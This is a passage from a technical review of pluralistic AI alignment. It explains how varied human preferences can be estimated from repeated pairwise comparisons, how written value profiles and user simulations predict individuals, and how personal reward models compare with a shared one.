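In another population, everyone favours A by 0.014. A again wins 53.6% of comparisons, but this time its average utility is also higher. If each person answers once, both populations produce the same data, independent votes of which 53.6% go to A. Recruiting a million more people would only make the estimate of 53.6% more precise. One vote per person also can't show that 60% of the first population favours A.

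If everyone answered twice, 86% of people in the divided population would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the uniform one. But the team can see this difference only if it knows which two answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues proved that, without that knowledge, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much preferences vary. Most of the methods developers use work this way.

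They also showed that two judgements from each person are enough to estimate the spread. The calculation takes the share of people who pick A both times and subtracts the square of A's overall share:

variance between people = P(A both times) − P(A)²

For the divided population, this variance is 0.466 − 0.536², or 0.179, so people's chances of picking A have a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. For the uniform population, it is zero. Shirali and colleagues then convert this figure into a variance in utilities, using an approximation that becomes less accurate as preferences get stronger.

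### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity they call distortion. It is the highest average utility that a method could have achieved, divided by the average utility it does achieve, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that the method may deliver a fifth of what was possible. When each person gives one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

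D = (b/2) × (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b)

This is 1.08 when b is 1 and 5.0 when b is 10. The noisier people's choices are, the less utility can be lost, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight when b is small, so win rates track average utility closely.

The proof uses a population like the following, with b = 10. Five people in a thousand value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 995 value that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.001. The five nearly always choose their reply, while the 995 choose almost at random, with a slight preference against it. These effects balance, so every reply wins half its comparisons against each of the others. The five people's reply has an average utility of 0.005, five times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

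Standard methods can do worse than this minimum. If training may change the language model without limit, reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most D², or about 25 when b is 10. For large b, the distortion is at least about b, roughly twice the minimum. With the usual limit on changes to the model, the distortion can grow exponentially with b. For some ways of pairing replies, it has no upper limit. The same results hold for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

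Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, D, with or without the restriction. It trains the model to produce a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which would pick blue in their example because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. With one comparison per person, no method has a better worst case, but Nash learning would still need luck to find the reply that the five people love.

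Real populations may be much easier to learn from than these. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models on simulated users, a third of whom liked long texts, a third medium and a third short. A model trained on pooled, anonymous judgements agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained only on pairs where all three types agreed reached 93.9%. This gain is modest and requires much more data, but preferences about length are far simpler than preferences about honesty or religion.

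### How many repeats are enough

To rank a set of options by average utility, how many times must each person, with a particular task, compare the same two options? Aiyer and Shao (October 2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, proved that a number of repeats on the order of log(1/gap) is necessary and sufficient, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options.

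The obvious method needs far more judgements from each person. It estimates each person's preference from her share of choices, limits the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over people. If someone's true preference is 1, any error makes the estimate too low. With d judgements per person, the resulting bias is on the order of 1/√d, and averaging over more people doesn't remove it. To shrink the bias below the gap, d must be on the order of 1/gap², so halving the gap requires four times as many judgements from each person.

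Aiyer and Shao's best-behaved estimator replaces each person's share of choices with a difference of sums. If she picks A in W of d comparisons, then

estimated preference for A = (H(W) − H(d − W))/b

where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) is 0. With b at 10, picking A three times out of three gives 0.18, and picking it twice gives 0.05.

The formula works because the Bradley–Terry formula, turned round, expresses a preference as an endless sum. If p is the person's chance of picking A and q is her chance of picking B, then

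b × preference = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

Here p² is the chance that she picks A twice in a row, p³ the chance that she picks it three times in a row, and so on. A team can observe streaks of three only if the same person answers three times. With d answers per person, the estimator equals the sum of the first d terms on average, and its bias is the sum of the later terms. Those terms shrink exponentially, so a logarithmic number of repeats is enough. One answer per person gives only the first term, p − q, and averaging that over people gives back the win rate.

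In the divided population above, where B is better by 0.04, this estimator wrongly puts A ahead when each person gives 11 or fewer answers. With 12 or more answers per person, it puts B ahead if enough people take part.

No estimator can avoid repeats altogether. The probability of any pattern of d answers depends only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. For every d, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share all these averages but rank the options in opposite orders. The two populations that both gave A 53.6% of the vote are an example with d = 1.

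The constant in "on the order of" depends heavily on b. When b is 1, their formula guarantees success with 28 repeats for a gap of 0.01 and 36 for a gap of 0.001, so a tenfold smaller gap requires about seven more questions. When b is 5, a gap of 0.01 requires about 1,600 repeats. People with strong preferences then pick the same option almost every time, so telling a strong preference from a very strong one takes a very large number of answers. These figures are for the worst case, and a population without extreme preferences needs fewer repeats.

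Aiyer and Shao's randomised scheme reduces the average number of answers each person must give. A computer randomly chooses how many questions to ask each person, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. The estimator then gives long series of answers extra weight because they are rare. With the settings used in the simulations, where b was 1, about 57% of people would answer only once. The average was between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, however small the gap. The longest series still has to grow with log(1/gap), and the number of people still has to grow with 1/gap².

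This scheme suits a team that wants only a population ranking, because errors in the individual estimates cancel across thousands of people. It is useless for personal value models, because a person who answers once gets an estimated preference of either 1 or −1, which is nearly meaningless.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to two or more comparisons per person, but only for methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other by majority vote, so the bound does not conflict with Aiyer and Shao's success. With slightly different numbers, the reply that five people in a thousand love would lose to every other reply in this way. Standard methods and Nash learning would avoid it, while Aiyer and Shao's estimators could rank it first because they measure how strongly those five people want it.

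The papers also treat repeated answers differently. Gölz and colleagues allow for a person giving the same answer every time she sees the same pair, in which case asking her again adds no information. Aiyer and Shao assume that she decides afresh each time.

Their positive result therefore depends on people being inconsistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider people who always choose what they prefer. Suppose half of them prefer B to A by 3 units and the other half prefer A to B by 1, so B is better by 1 on average. If the first half preferred B by only 1 and the second half preferred A by 3, A would be better by 1 on average. The votes split evenly in both cases, and asking again would give the same answers. People's choices reveal how strong their preferences are only if they sometimes choose the option they like less, with a probability that follows the Bradley–Terry curve.

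### Three assumptions to check

Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated people, including populations built from votes on Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots. Three of the assumptions may not hold for real people.

Repeated answers may not be independent, because people remember their earlier ones. If Marta sees the same two comments five times in an afternoon, she will probably remember what she chose and stick to it. The estimator would treat her consistency as a strong preference. If everyone behaved this way, it would rank any two options by their win rate, as if each person had answered once. Leaving a few weeks between repeats weakens memory but gives people time to change their minds. The team could instead use new pairs that differ in the same respect, such as a frank and a gentle comment on another letter, but would then have to assume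 that Marta's preference carries over.

The noise level, b, must be known. If it is the same for everyone, a wrong value scales all the estimated differences by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If it varies between people, the ranking is also in doubt, because answers depend only on b times the preference. In the divided population, suppose the 60% who favour A have a b of 5 and a preference of 0.4, while the 40% who favour B have a b of 20 and a preference of 0.2. A is now better on average, by 0.16, but every answer has the same probability as before, so no number of repeats can distinguish this case from the original one. A team could add a few comparisons with an obvious right answer to find out who is careless, though someone may be careful with easy questions and still answer hard ones inconsistently.

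The assumption that is hardest to justify is that utilities are comparable between people. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 counts a preference of 0.2 equally for Marta and Tom, but we can't tell from their choices whether it matters equally to them. Asking them to rate its importance doesn't settle this, because people use rating scales differently, and asking what they would pay gives more weight to the rich.

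Shirali and colleagues offer a partial defence of averaging. Comparisons reveal only differences between a person's utilities, so adding 10 to all of Tom's would change none of his answers. It could change the result of a rule that favours whoever is worst off, but a weighted sum would rank the options as before. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only rules whose rankings never change this way. The proof leaves the choice of weights open. Equal weights are the natural default, but a government might want to count disadvantaged people more, and the paper treats the choice as a social and policy question. A team that doesn't want to compare utilities between people can instead estimate the share who prefer each option, but then a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

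### What to record

Many datasets fall far short of these requirements. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Because users write their own prompts, those votes would rarely have repeated a comparison. Arena ranks chatbots with a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, so the results on Borda count and distortion apply to its leaderboard. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, since the ranking can depend on which models people compare.

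The easiest improvement is to give each person a random code and store it with every judgement. If a dataset is released without these codes, nobody can work out afterwards which judgements came from the same person. The code needn't be linked to a name, but a long series of judgements may still identify someone, so the team should restrict access to the full records.

Each record should also contain the prompt, the full text of both replies, the order they appeared in, the time, and the probability that the system would choose that pair. Later researchers can use those probabilities to reweight the comparisons and check whether the ranking depends on which pairs people were shown.

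A team should spend some of its budget on repeats. It could show a random subset of people some of their earlier pairs again a few weeks later, with the replies in the opposite order and their previous answers hidden. Two answers per pair are enough for a rough estimate of how much people differ. To rank options by average utility, the team should first guess the smallest gap that would matter and a plausible range for b, then simulate people to find out how many repeats it needs. It should also recompute the ranking with b higher for some groups than for others. If the order of two options changes, it should report that it can't tell from the data which is better on average.

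## Describing a person to a language model in words

Once a team has collected answers, judgements or records of behaviour from Marta, it can write down what this data suggests about her, put the text in a language model's prompt, and have the model predict how she would answer a new question. The model's parameters are the same for everyone, so adding a person takes only another page of text. Marta can also read that page, which she couldn't do with the numbers in a trained reward model.

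### What to put in the prompt

The simplest description, which researchers call a persona prompt, is a list of demographics, such as "a 52-year-old woman with a degree who lives in Ohio". Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographics of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the best model only tied with the table, at 59%. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models were right 17% to 28% of the time and the table about 39%. A team with enough survey data to build such a table would have gained no accuracy from these persona prompts, though stronger models have come out since.

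Questionnaire answers are more specific than demographics, but a model may not make good use of a long list of them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method steers each reply towards two of a user's values. They found that prompts naming only those two, along with up to two relevant values the user cared little about, produced replies that fitted the user's priorities better than prompts describing all 19 values. The shorter prompts also did better than prompts giving the user's demographics.

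Past judgements, such as which of two comments Marta preferred, are closer still to what the model has to predict. Written history, such as old chats and reviews, is more plentiful, but most of it is irrelevant to the question at hand. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that pasting in a user's history made reward models worse at picking the reply that suited that user.

A person's history can also mislead a model by what it leaves out. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. Its answers agreed moderately with people's own, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Perhaps people who value tradition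 seldom mention it in casual chat.

An interview transcript is the richest input, because people can explain their reasons and the interviewer can ask about anything they leave out. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to build agents that represented more than 1,000 real people.

### Turning judgements into a value profile

A value profile is a short written description of a person's values, inferred from her earlier judgements. Sorensen and colleagues randomly split each rater's judgements into one set for writing the profile and another for testing it. A language model called the encoder reads the first set and lists values or beliefs the rater may hold. The researchers instruct it to list general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and allow it to speculate. Another model, the decoder, reads only this list and a new item, and gives a probability for each possible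 rating. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. The decoder therefore needs training once for each kind of task, but not for each person.

Suppose Marta chooses between a frank and a gentle comment on six documents. She picks the gentle comment on a letter to a friend, a poem and a wedding speech, all of which she wrote herself. She picks the frank one on a lease, a tax notice and a letter from her doctor. Counting her choices suggests a 50% chance that she will want frankness next time. An encoder might instead write:

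- Values tact about personal and creative work.
- Wants plain facts when money or health is at stake.

If Marta next asks for comments on her short story, a decoder with this profile might give the gentle comment a probability of 85%.

Marta's six choices fit another profile equally well, in which she wants tact about anything she wrote and frankness about everything else. Both profiles predict the gentle comment on the short story, but they make different predictions about a business plan that she wrote and intends to put her savings into. Sorensen and colleagues warn that when several sets of values would explain a person's ratings, the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily. Asking Marta about the business plan would help decide between the profiles, while asking about more of her poems would not.

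### How much information a description carries

To compare profiles with other descriptions, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much each one improves the decoder's predictions. The loss on a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. They train one decoder without any information about the rater and another with the description, then average each decoder's losses over new raters:

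usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose 60% of people would want the gentle comment on a short story. Without Marta's profile, the decoder gives that comment a probability of 60%, for a loss of 0.51 if she picks it. With her profile, the decoder gives it 85%, for a loss of 0.16, so the profile reduces the loss by 0.35. But if she picks the frank comment, the profile increases the loss by 0.98, from 0.92 to 1.90. A profile therefore scores well only if the confident predictions it leads to are usually right.

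The table shows results for the four larger datasets in the study, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Accuracy of predicted ratings | US political and social opinions | Hate speech | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | Moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 59.2% |
| Demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% | not available |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
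| Past judgements (up to 16 or 32) | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| Share of the judgements' information that the profile kept | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

Past judgements carried the most information, usually followed by profiles and then demographics. On the opinion survey, demographics slightly beat profiles because they included political ideology. Ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%.

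Profiles kept over 70% of the information in the judgements on all four datasets. The 94% on the moral dataset is a poor guide to how well profiles describe people, because the "raters" in that dataset are single values, rights or duties, such as individual liberty, which are much easier to summarise than a person. On the other three datasets, a profile carried about as much information as four to eight raw judgements. A team that cares only about accuracy should put the raw judgements into the prompt, if they fit and the decoder has been trained to use them.

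A profile's usefulness also depends on which model writes it. On the toxicity data, profiles written by two smaller models made the decoder's predictions slightly worse than having no information. The study also provides little evidence about preferences between chatbot replies, because its only data of that kind came from PRISM, where the results were too noisy to rank the methods.

### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

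In the test that Jiang and colleagues first posted in 2024, language models of that time predicted people's remaining answers with 55% to 65% accuracy when each question had two sides. GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics alone, and 60.6% with 50 statements about the person. With 200 statements, it did only a little better, at 63.5%.

The statements contained far more information than GPT-4o used. Jiang and colleagues also predicted a person's answers by finding the other respondents who shared the most answers with that person and taking their majority view. This method, which uses no language model, was right 73.7% of the time, almost as often as the small model they trained. On a harder version of the task with finer answer options, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements (35.6%) than with demographics alone (40.7%).

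The newer scores come from a different test, in *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). A language model summarised each person's answers, using a separate prompt for each of 13 topics and another for demographics. Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted the person's answers on one topic from the remaining summaries, with everything about that topic hidden. Across 480 people in 12 countries, accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 52.1% when the prompt listed statements in the style of Jiang and colleagues. The summaries raised accuracy most in Britain, by 13.7 points, and hardly at all in Egypt.

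These scores don't show whether models have improved since 2024. The two studies score answers differently, and hiding a whole topic makes the task harder because the model can't infer someone's view on one religious question from her answers to others. Wang and colleagues compare their summaries only with other ways of describing the person, so it isn't clear whether 57.4% beats guessing the most popular answer. They also report 90.8% accuracy on questions whose answers had gone into the summaries, but this measures how well the summaries preserve a person's answers rather than how well they predict new ones.

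### Training a model to write better descriptions

A description may read well and still leave out what a model needs to predict the person. *RLPF* (2024) trained a model to summarise users' past activities, rewarding it when another model could predict a user's next activity from the summary. This kind of reward shows whether a summary worked but doesn't identify what information was missing.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) uses written feedback instead of a bare reward. The method starts with a real conversation between a person and a chatbot. One model describes what the person wanted and how they behave, including how they phrase requests and react to replies. Another model uses only this description to play the person in a new conversation with a chatbot. A judge model compares the two conversations and explains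 where the description fell short, and the first model rewrites it.

The simulated users' likeness to the real ones, rated from 1 to 10, rose from 3.41 before feedback to 4.93 after one round and 6.10 after ten. Running simulations for every new person takes a lot of computation, so Mehri and colleagues trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved descriptions directly. It scored 4.95 without any feedback on the person being described, compared with 3.90 for GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model. The same small model scored only 3.57 when trained on scores alone. After training on written feedback, it used fewer vague labels such as "goal-oriented" and described more specific habits, such as adding requirements one at a time.

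The scores overstate how well the method would predict a person, because each description comes from the same conversation that the simulator then has to reproduce. Mehri and colleagues therefore tested the method on 147 people with at least two conversations, using a description from one conversation to simulate the person in another. This worked modestly better than using a description of a randomly chosen person. The descriptions also capture how people talk to chatbots more than what they value. A team could adapt the method to values by comparing a person's predicted judgements with her actual ones and feeding the differences back to the model that writes her description, but the study did not test this.

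Better descriptions also make people easier to identify. When GPT-5.4 mini read the trained model's description of a person, it picked out another conversation by that person from four candidates 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it read the conversations themselves. Chance was 25%. Teams should therefore protect these descriptions as carefully as the data used to write them.

### Stereotypes, wording and the typical user

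Every description leaves things out, and a language model often fills the gaps with stereotypes. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing how much of the variation in answers a demographic trait explains among real people and in models' predictions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the predictions. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10% among real people and 60% to 69% in the predictions. Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a model gives only the most likely answer, because it then tends to predict the same answer for people with the same description. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave a probability for each option, and the larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

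Leaving out demographics can reduce accuracy, which fell from 57.4% to 54.8% on hidden topics when Wang and colleagues removed them. A team that includes demographics should check that its predictions don't exaggerate the real differences between groups.

The wording and layout of a prompt can change predictions too. On the World Values Survey questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 17% of the time when Chen and colleagues asked it for a single answer, and 27% when they asked for a probability for each option and took the most probable one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that models' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options. The simplest precaution is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, average the predictions, and report how much they varied.

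Models also tend to drift towards a typical user when a description lacks detail, and even a detailed profile may capture little more than a person's type. Sorensen and colleagues assigned each rater the one of eight shared profiles that best fitted her judgements. The shared profiles gave 60.8% accuracy on US opinions, compared with 60.3% for personal profiles, and 76.9% on toxicity, compared with 75.7%. Personal profiles did better on hate speech, with 74.8% compared with 73.1%. A team can check its own profiles by swapping them between people, as Mehri and colleagues did with their descriptions. If the predictions hardly get worse, the profiles contain little that is specific to each person.

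### Letting people correct their descriptions

If Marta's profile states that she wants frankness whenever money is at stake, she can point out that this doesn't apply to her own business plan. Much of the research on such corrections concerns recommender systems. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes written profiles that users can edit, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. *SteerEval* (2026) compared several ways of editing a profile and found that all of them changed the recommendations to some extent. Rewriting the whole profile seemed to work best, probably because it left no old lines that contradicted the new ones, but it would also take users the most effort. A system also has to keep a user's correction when new data contradict it, and *CLEAR* (2026) gives explicit edits precedence over its own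 inferences.

People can also make corrections while the description is being written. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 participants judge whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully, and 9 others decide what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas. After each participant had explained a few judgements, a language model guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. The participant responded, then judged the case where the model's prediction was least certain. The model then predicted that person's further judgements, with the whole transcript as its prompt. This was 9% to 12% more accurate than a similar method without the reflective dialogue. The participants all came from one university, and the model was GPT-3.5, so the size of the improvement may not be the same for other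 people or models.

People's approval is weak evidence that a description is accurate. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, although the AI's questionnaire answers had matched theirs only moderately. People may also edit a profile to describe who they would like to be. Marta, for example, might delete "values tact about personal and creative work" because she wants to be someone who welcomes criticism.

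A team should therefore keep both the original profile and the edited one, and test each against judgements that weren't used to produce either. Even if Marta's edit makes the predictions worse, it is evidence of what she would approve of on reflection.

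## Learning a reward for each person

A written profile affects predictions only through a language model's reading of it. A team can instead fit a reward function to each person's judgements. Fitting one from scratch usually takes thousands of judgements per person (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). Most methods therefore learn a few features of replies from everyone's pooled judgements, and estimate only how much each feature matters to each person.

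### A weighted sum of shared features

The usual formula for a person's reward is

reward = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + wK × fK

Here f1 to fK are the reply's scores on K features, which are the same for everyone, and w1 to wK are the person's own weights. The rewards replace the utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a frank comment on Marta's letter scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two features, and a gentle comment scores 0.3 and 0.9. Tom's weights are 2 and 1, so his reward is 1.8 for the frank comment (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) and 1.5 for the gentle one. With b = 1, he picks the frank comment with probability 0.57. Marta's weights are 1 and 2, so her rewards are 1.2 and 2.1, and she picks the frank comment with probability 0.29.

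This structure is called low-rank because a few features would be enough to fill in a table of rewards with a row for every person and a column for every reply. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds its features from an existing reward model, which converts each request and reply into 4,096 numbers. Training finds the combinations of those numbers that best explain people's choices. For a new person, *LoRe* keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which is a small and stable calculation.

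Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same formula, but where LoRe requires weights that aren't negative and add up to 1, PReF allows any weights and penalises large ones. Large weights in PReF may reflect a person's strong preferences or careful answers, for the same reason that comparisons can't separate b from utility.

The features aren't unique either. Doubling every reply's score on a feature and halving everyone's weight for it changes no prediction, and neither does blending two features and adjusting the weights to match. A team can therefore compare Marta's weights with Tom's only within one fitted model. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name their features from the replies that scored highest and lowest, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". It is encouraging that the labels resembled traits they had built into their simulated users, but real people have no built-in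 traits to check the labels against.

More features can describe people in more detail, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 judgements per person, PReF improved little beyond six features.

### Choosing informative questions

Some questions reveal more about a person's weights than others. PReF keeps track of what it has learned about each person in a matrix:

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + cI

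Each earlier question adds one term to the sum. In that term, d is the difference between the two replies' feature scores, and p is the predicted chance that the person picks the first reply. The constant c comes from the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference for that pair, and PReF asks about the pair with the highest uncertainty.

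Suppose Marta has answered four questions about comments that differed by 1 on the first feature and were equal on the second. If every choice was a close call, p(1 − p) was 0.25 each time. With c at 0.1, H has an entry of 1.1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. Another pair that differs by 1 on the first feature alone has an uncertainty of 0.95, while a pair that differs by 1 on the second alone has 3.2. PReF would therefore ask about the second feature next. Predictable answers reduce uncertainty less because they add less to H. If p had been 0.95, each answer would have added only about 0.05.

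PReF can have a language model write two replies that differ in the most uncertain direction, so it doesn't have to search for a suitable pair. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 answers set the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one was GPT-4o's ordinary reply and the other was adapted to the person. Volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated users, so it is impressive that they worked for real people. But the study didn't show volunteers replies adapted to somebody else, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

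Answers to chosen questions are also harder to reuse. The chosen pairs tend to be unusual, so the share of frank comments Marta picks among them doesn't estimate how often she would pick frankness in ordinary use. And the method will never select questions about something that none of its features captures. A team should mix in some random pairs to test the model and find out what the features miss.

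### Other ways to represent a person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, which uses an encoder network to convert a person's judgements into a list of numbers, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. A second network takes this list and a reply and gives a reward. Adding noise to the list during training encourages the second network to give sensible rewards for people unlike any in the data. VPL doesn't need to fit weights for a new person, but it seems to make poor use of additional answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test with simulated users, replies steered by VPL beat unsteered ones 78% of the time after 5 answers and 80% after 10 or 20. PReF's win rate rose from 77% to 85%.

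*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal reply, represented as a point in a space of features, and a reply's reward falls with its distance from the person's own mixture of these points. The model can then easily express that Marta likes warmth but finds some comments too warm, whereas under a weighted sum, more warmth would always be better for her.

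PAL was tested on a dataset of Reddit post summaries that replaced people's real choices with a rule under which each user always preferred either longer or shorter summaries. After 10 judgements from each new user, PAL predicted 92% of their choices, compared with 55% for a model without personalisation. Ten judgements are plenty to learn which length a user prefers, but people's values are seldom so simple.

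Meta-learning tries to make better use of a handful of judgements by choosing a good starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give everyone the same initial weights and move them one small step towards each person's answers:

w = w0 − a × (slope of the person's loss at w0)

The size of the step is a. During training, the method takes this step using a tenth of a person's judgements and measures how well the new weights predict the rest. It then adjusts w0 and the features so that the step works better for the next person. It also counts people more heavily if it predicts their choices badly. If someone supplies only three judgements, their weights stay close to the starting weights, which is sensible because three judgements provide little evidence.

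However a method sets the weights, they have no effect if the components they combine all behave alike. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models made of several "experts", which each score replies, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given request. Ordinary training produced experts that scored replies in similar ways. When the researchers penalised that similarity and had the router rely on few experts at a time, adapting the router to a new set of preferences with 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points with ordinary training. The experts also became easier to interpret, because most specialised in a recognisable subject such as cooking. In one test, however, these changes lowered overall accuracy before adaptation by two to three points.

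A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment in words before it gives a score or picks a reply. *P-GenRM* (2026) is one that judges replies on dimensions suited to the person, such as philosophical engagement, structure or nuance, whereas many earlier methods use a fixed list. It also groups users into prototypes and can use extra computation on each judgement, which adds a limited delay. This resembles a value profile, because the personal part of the model is again in words that someone could read.

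### Why the people must differ

The quality of shared features depends on the judgements used to learn them. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) sets out when a system can learn these features efficiently. Kang measures efficiency by regret, the reward a person loses when the system recommends the reply it ranks first instead of the one that is truly best for her. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learning method in a broad class. When users are diverse and the data is collected in advance, the number of judgements needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε).

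To state the condition, let G be the average of wwᵀ over users, where w is a user's list of weights. Consider a rival set of features that would change somebody's best reply while leaving everyone's weights almost the same. Let g be the difference between the rival's scores for a reply and the true ones. The condition is that, for all such rivals,

average of gᵀGg over requests and replies ≥ some fixed number above 0

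The quantity gᵀGg is the average over users of (w·g)², the squared change in a user's reward. So the condition means that if a mistake about the features could change a recommendation, it must also noticeably change some users' rewards, and those users' choices can then reveal it. The condition always holds if the users' weights span every direction, meaning that no feature or combination of features has zero weight for everyone.

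Suppose everyone in the training data has Tom's weights, 2 and 1. The true scores are 0.8 and 0.2 for the frank comment and 0.3 and 0.9 for the gentle one, but training might instead learn 0.4 and 1.0 for the frank comment and 0.6 and 0.3 for the gentle one. Both sets of scores give everyone a reward of 1.8 for the frank comment and 1.5 for the gentle one, so more judgements from these people can't show which set is right. If Marta then joins with weights of 1 and 2, the wrong scores predict that she picks the frank comment 77% of the time, but the true figure is 29%. For the frank comment, gᵀGg is 0 when everyone is like Tom. It rises to 0.72 if half the users are like Marta, and their choices would then rule out the wrong scores.

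Recruiting a thousand people who all trade frankness against warmth at the same rate therefore reveals no more about the separate features than asking one person all the questions. Variety in age or nationality helps only if it brings variety in such trade-offs. A team could use a short values questionnaire to find people with unusual priorities and invite more of them to the long sessions. Their answers improve the model of everyone, because they separate features that usually go together. The team would then give each of them less weight in the population estimate, as Pew does with groups it oversamples.

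The theorem supports this advice less strongly than it first appears to. Kang assumes that each person's best reply beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, under every set of features and weights in the class considered. A rival set that leaves everybody's rewards almost unchanged can't overturn that margin, so the diversity condition seems to hold automatically under this assumption. The theorem also covers a fixed set of users, while the example of Marta concerns a newcomer. The evidence so far comes from simulations, where regret levelled off as predicted in a diverse group of ten artificial users. The argument from Marta's example doesn't depend on the theorem or the simulations, because it follows directly from the weighted sum.

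### From a reward to a reply

A reward function can predict which of two replies Marta would pick, but it doesn't generate replies. A team can use it in three main ways to adapt a chatbot to her.

The first is to fine-tune the language model on her reward, as in the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Doing this for millions of people would take an enormous amount of computation. Training one language model per feature and mixing the models according to each person's weights takes less.

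In guided decoding, the language model stays the same and the reward influences each piece of text as the model writes it:

score of next piece = ln(probability) + s × reward

The setting s controls how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the model gives "unclear" a 50% chance of being the next word and "lovely" a 30% chance, and Marta's reward is 0.2 for "unclear" and 0.9 for "lovely". With s at 0.5, the scores are −0.59 and −0.75, so the model writes "unclear". With s at 1, they are −0.49 and −0.30, so it writes "lovely". The method's weakness is that it relies on rewards for unfinished sentences, while most reward models learn from judgements of whole replies.

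The third way, best-of-N sampling, is to generate N replies and keep the one with the highest reward. It scores only complete replies, but when N is 16 the system has to generate 16 replies for every one it uses.

### Personal rewards against a shared one

A personal reward is useful only if it outperforms a single reward fitted to everyone's judgements. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this for LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL and several other methods. They used PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings from around the world, training on 1,232 people and testing on 139 others. For each of the 139, they fitted the personal reward to some of the person's judgements and tested it on others. The shared reward model predicted 77.9% of the test choices correctly. Every personal model did worse, from 74.3% for PReF to 52.8% for a method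 that trained a separate small network for each person.

To save computing, those figures used one test comparison per person, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for each method. On the full test data, the shared model still came first, but by a much smaller margin, with 64.5% against 62.7% for the best personal model. A second shared model, which averaged its scores over all the pieces of a reply, scored 59.2%, below four of the personal models. The design of the shared model therefore mattered more than whether the model was personal.

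Other researchers have tested some of the same methods on PRISM:
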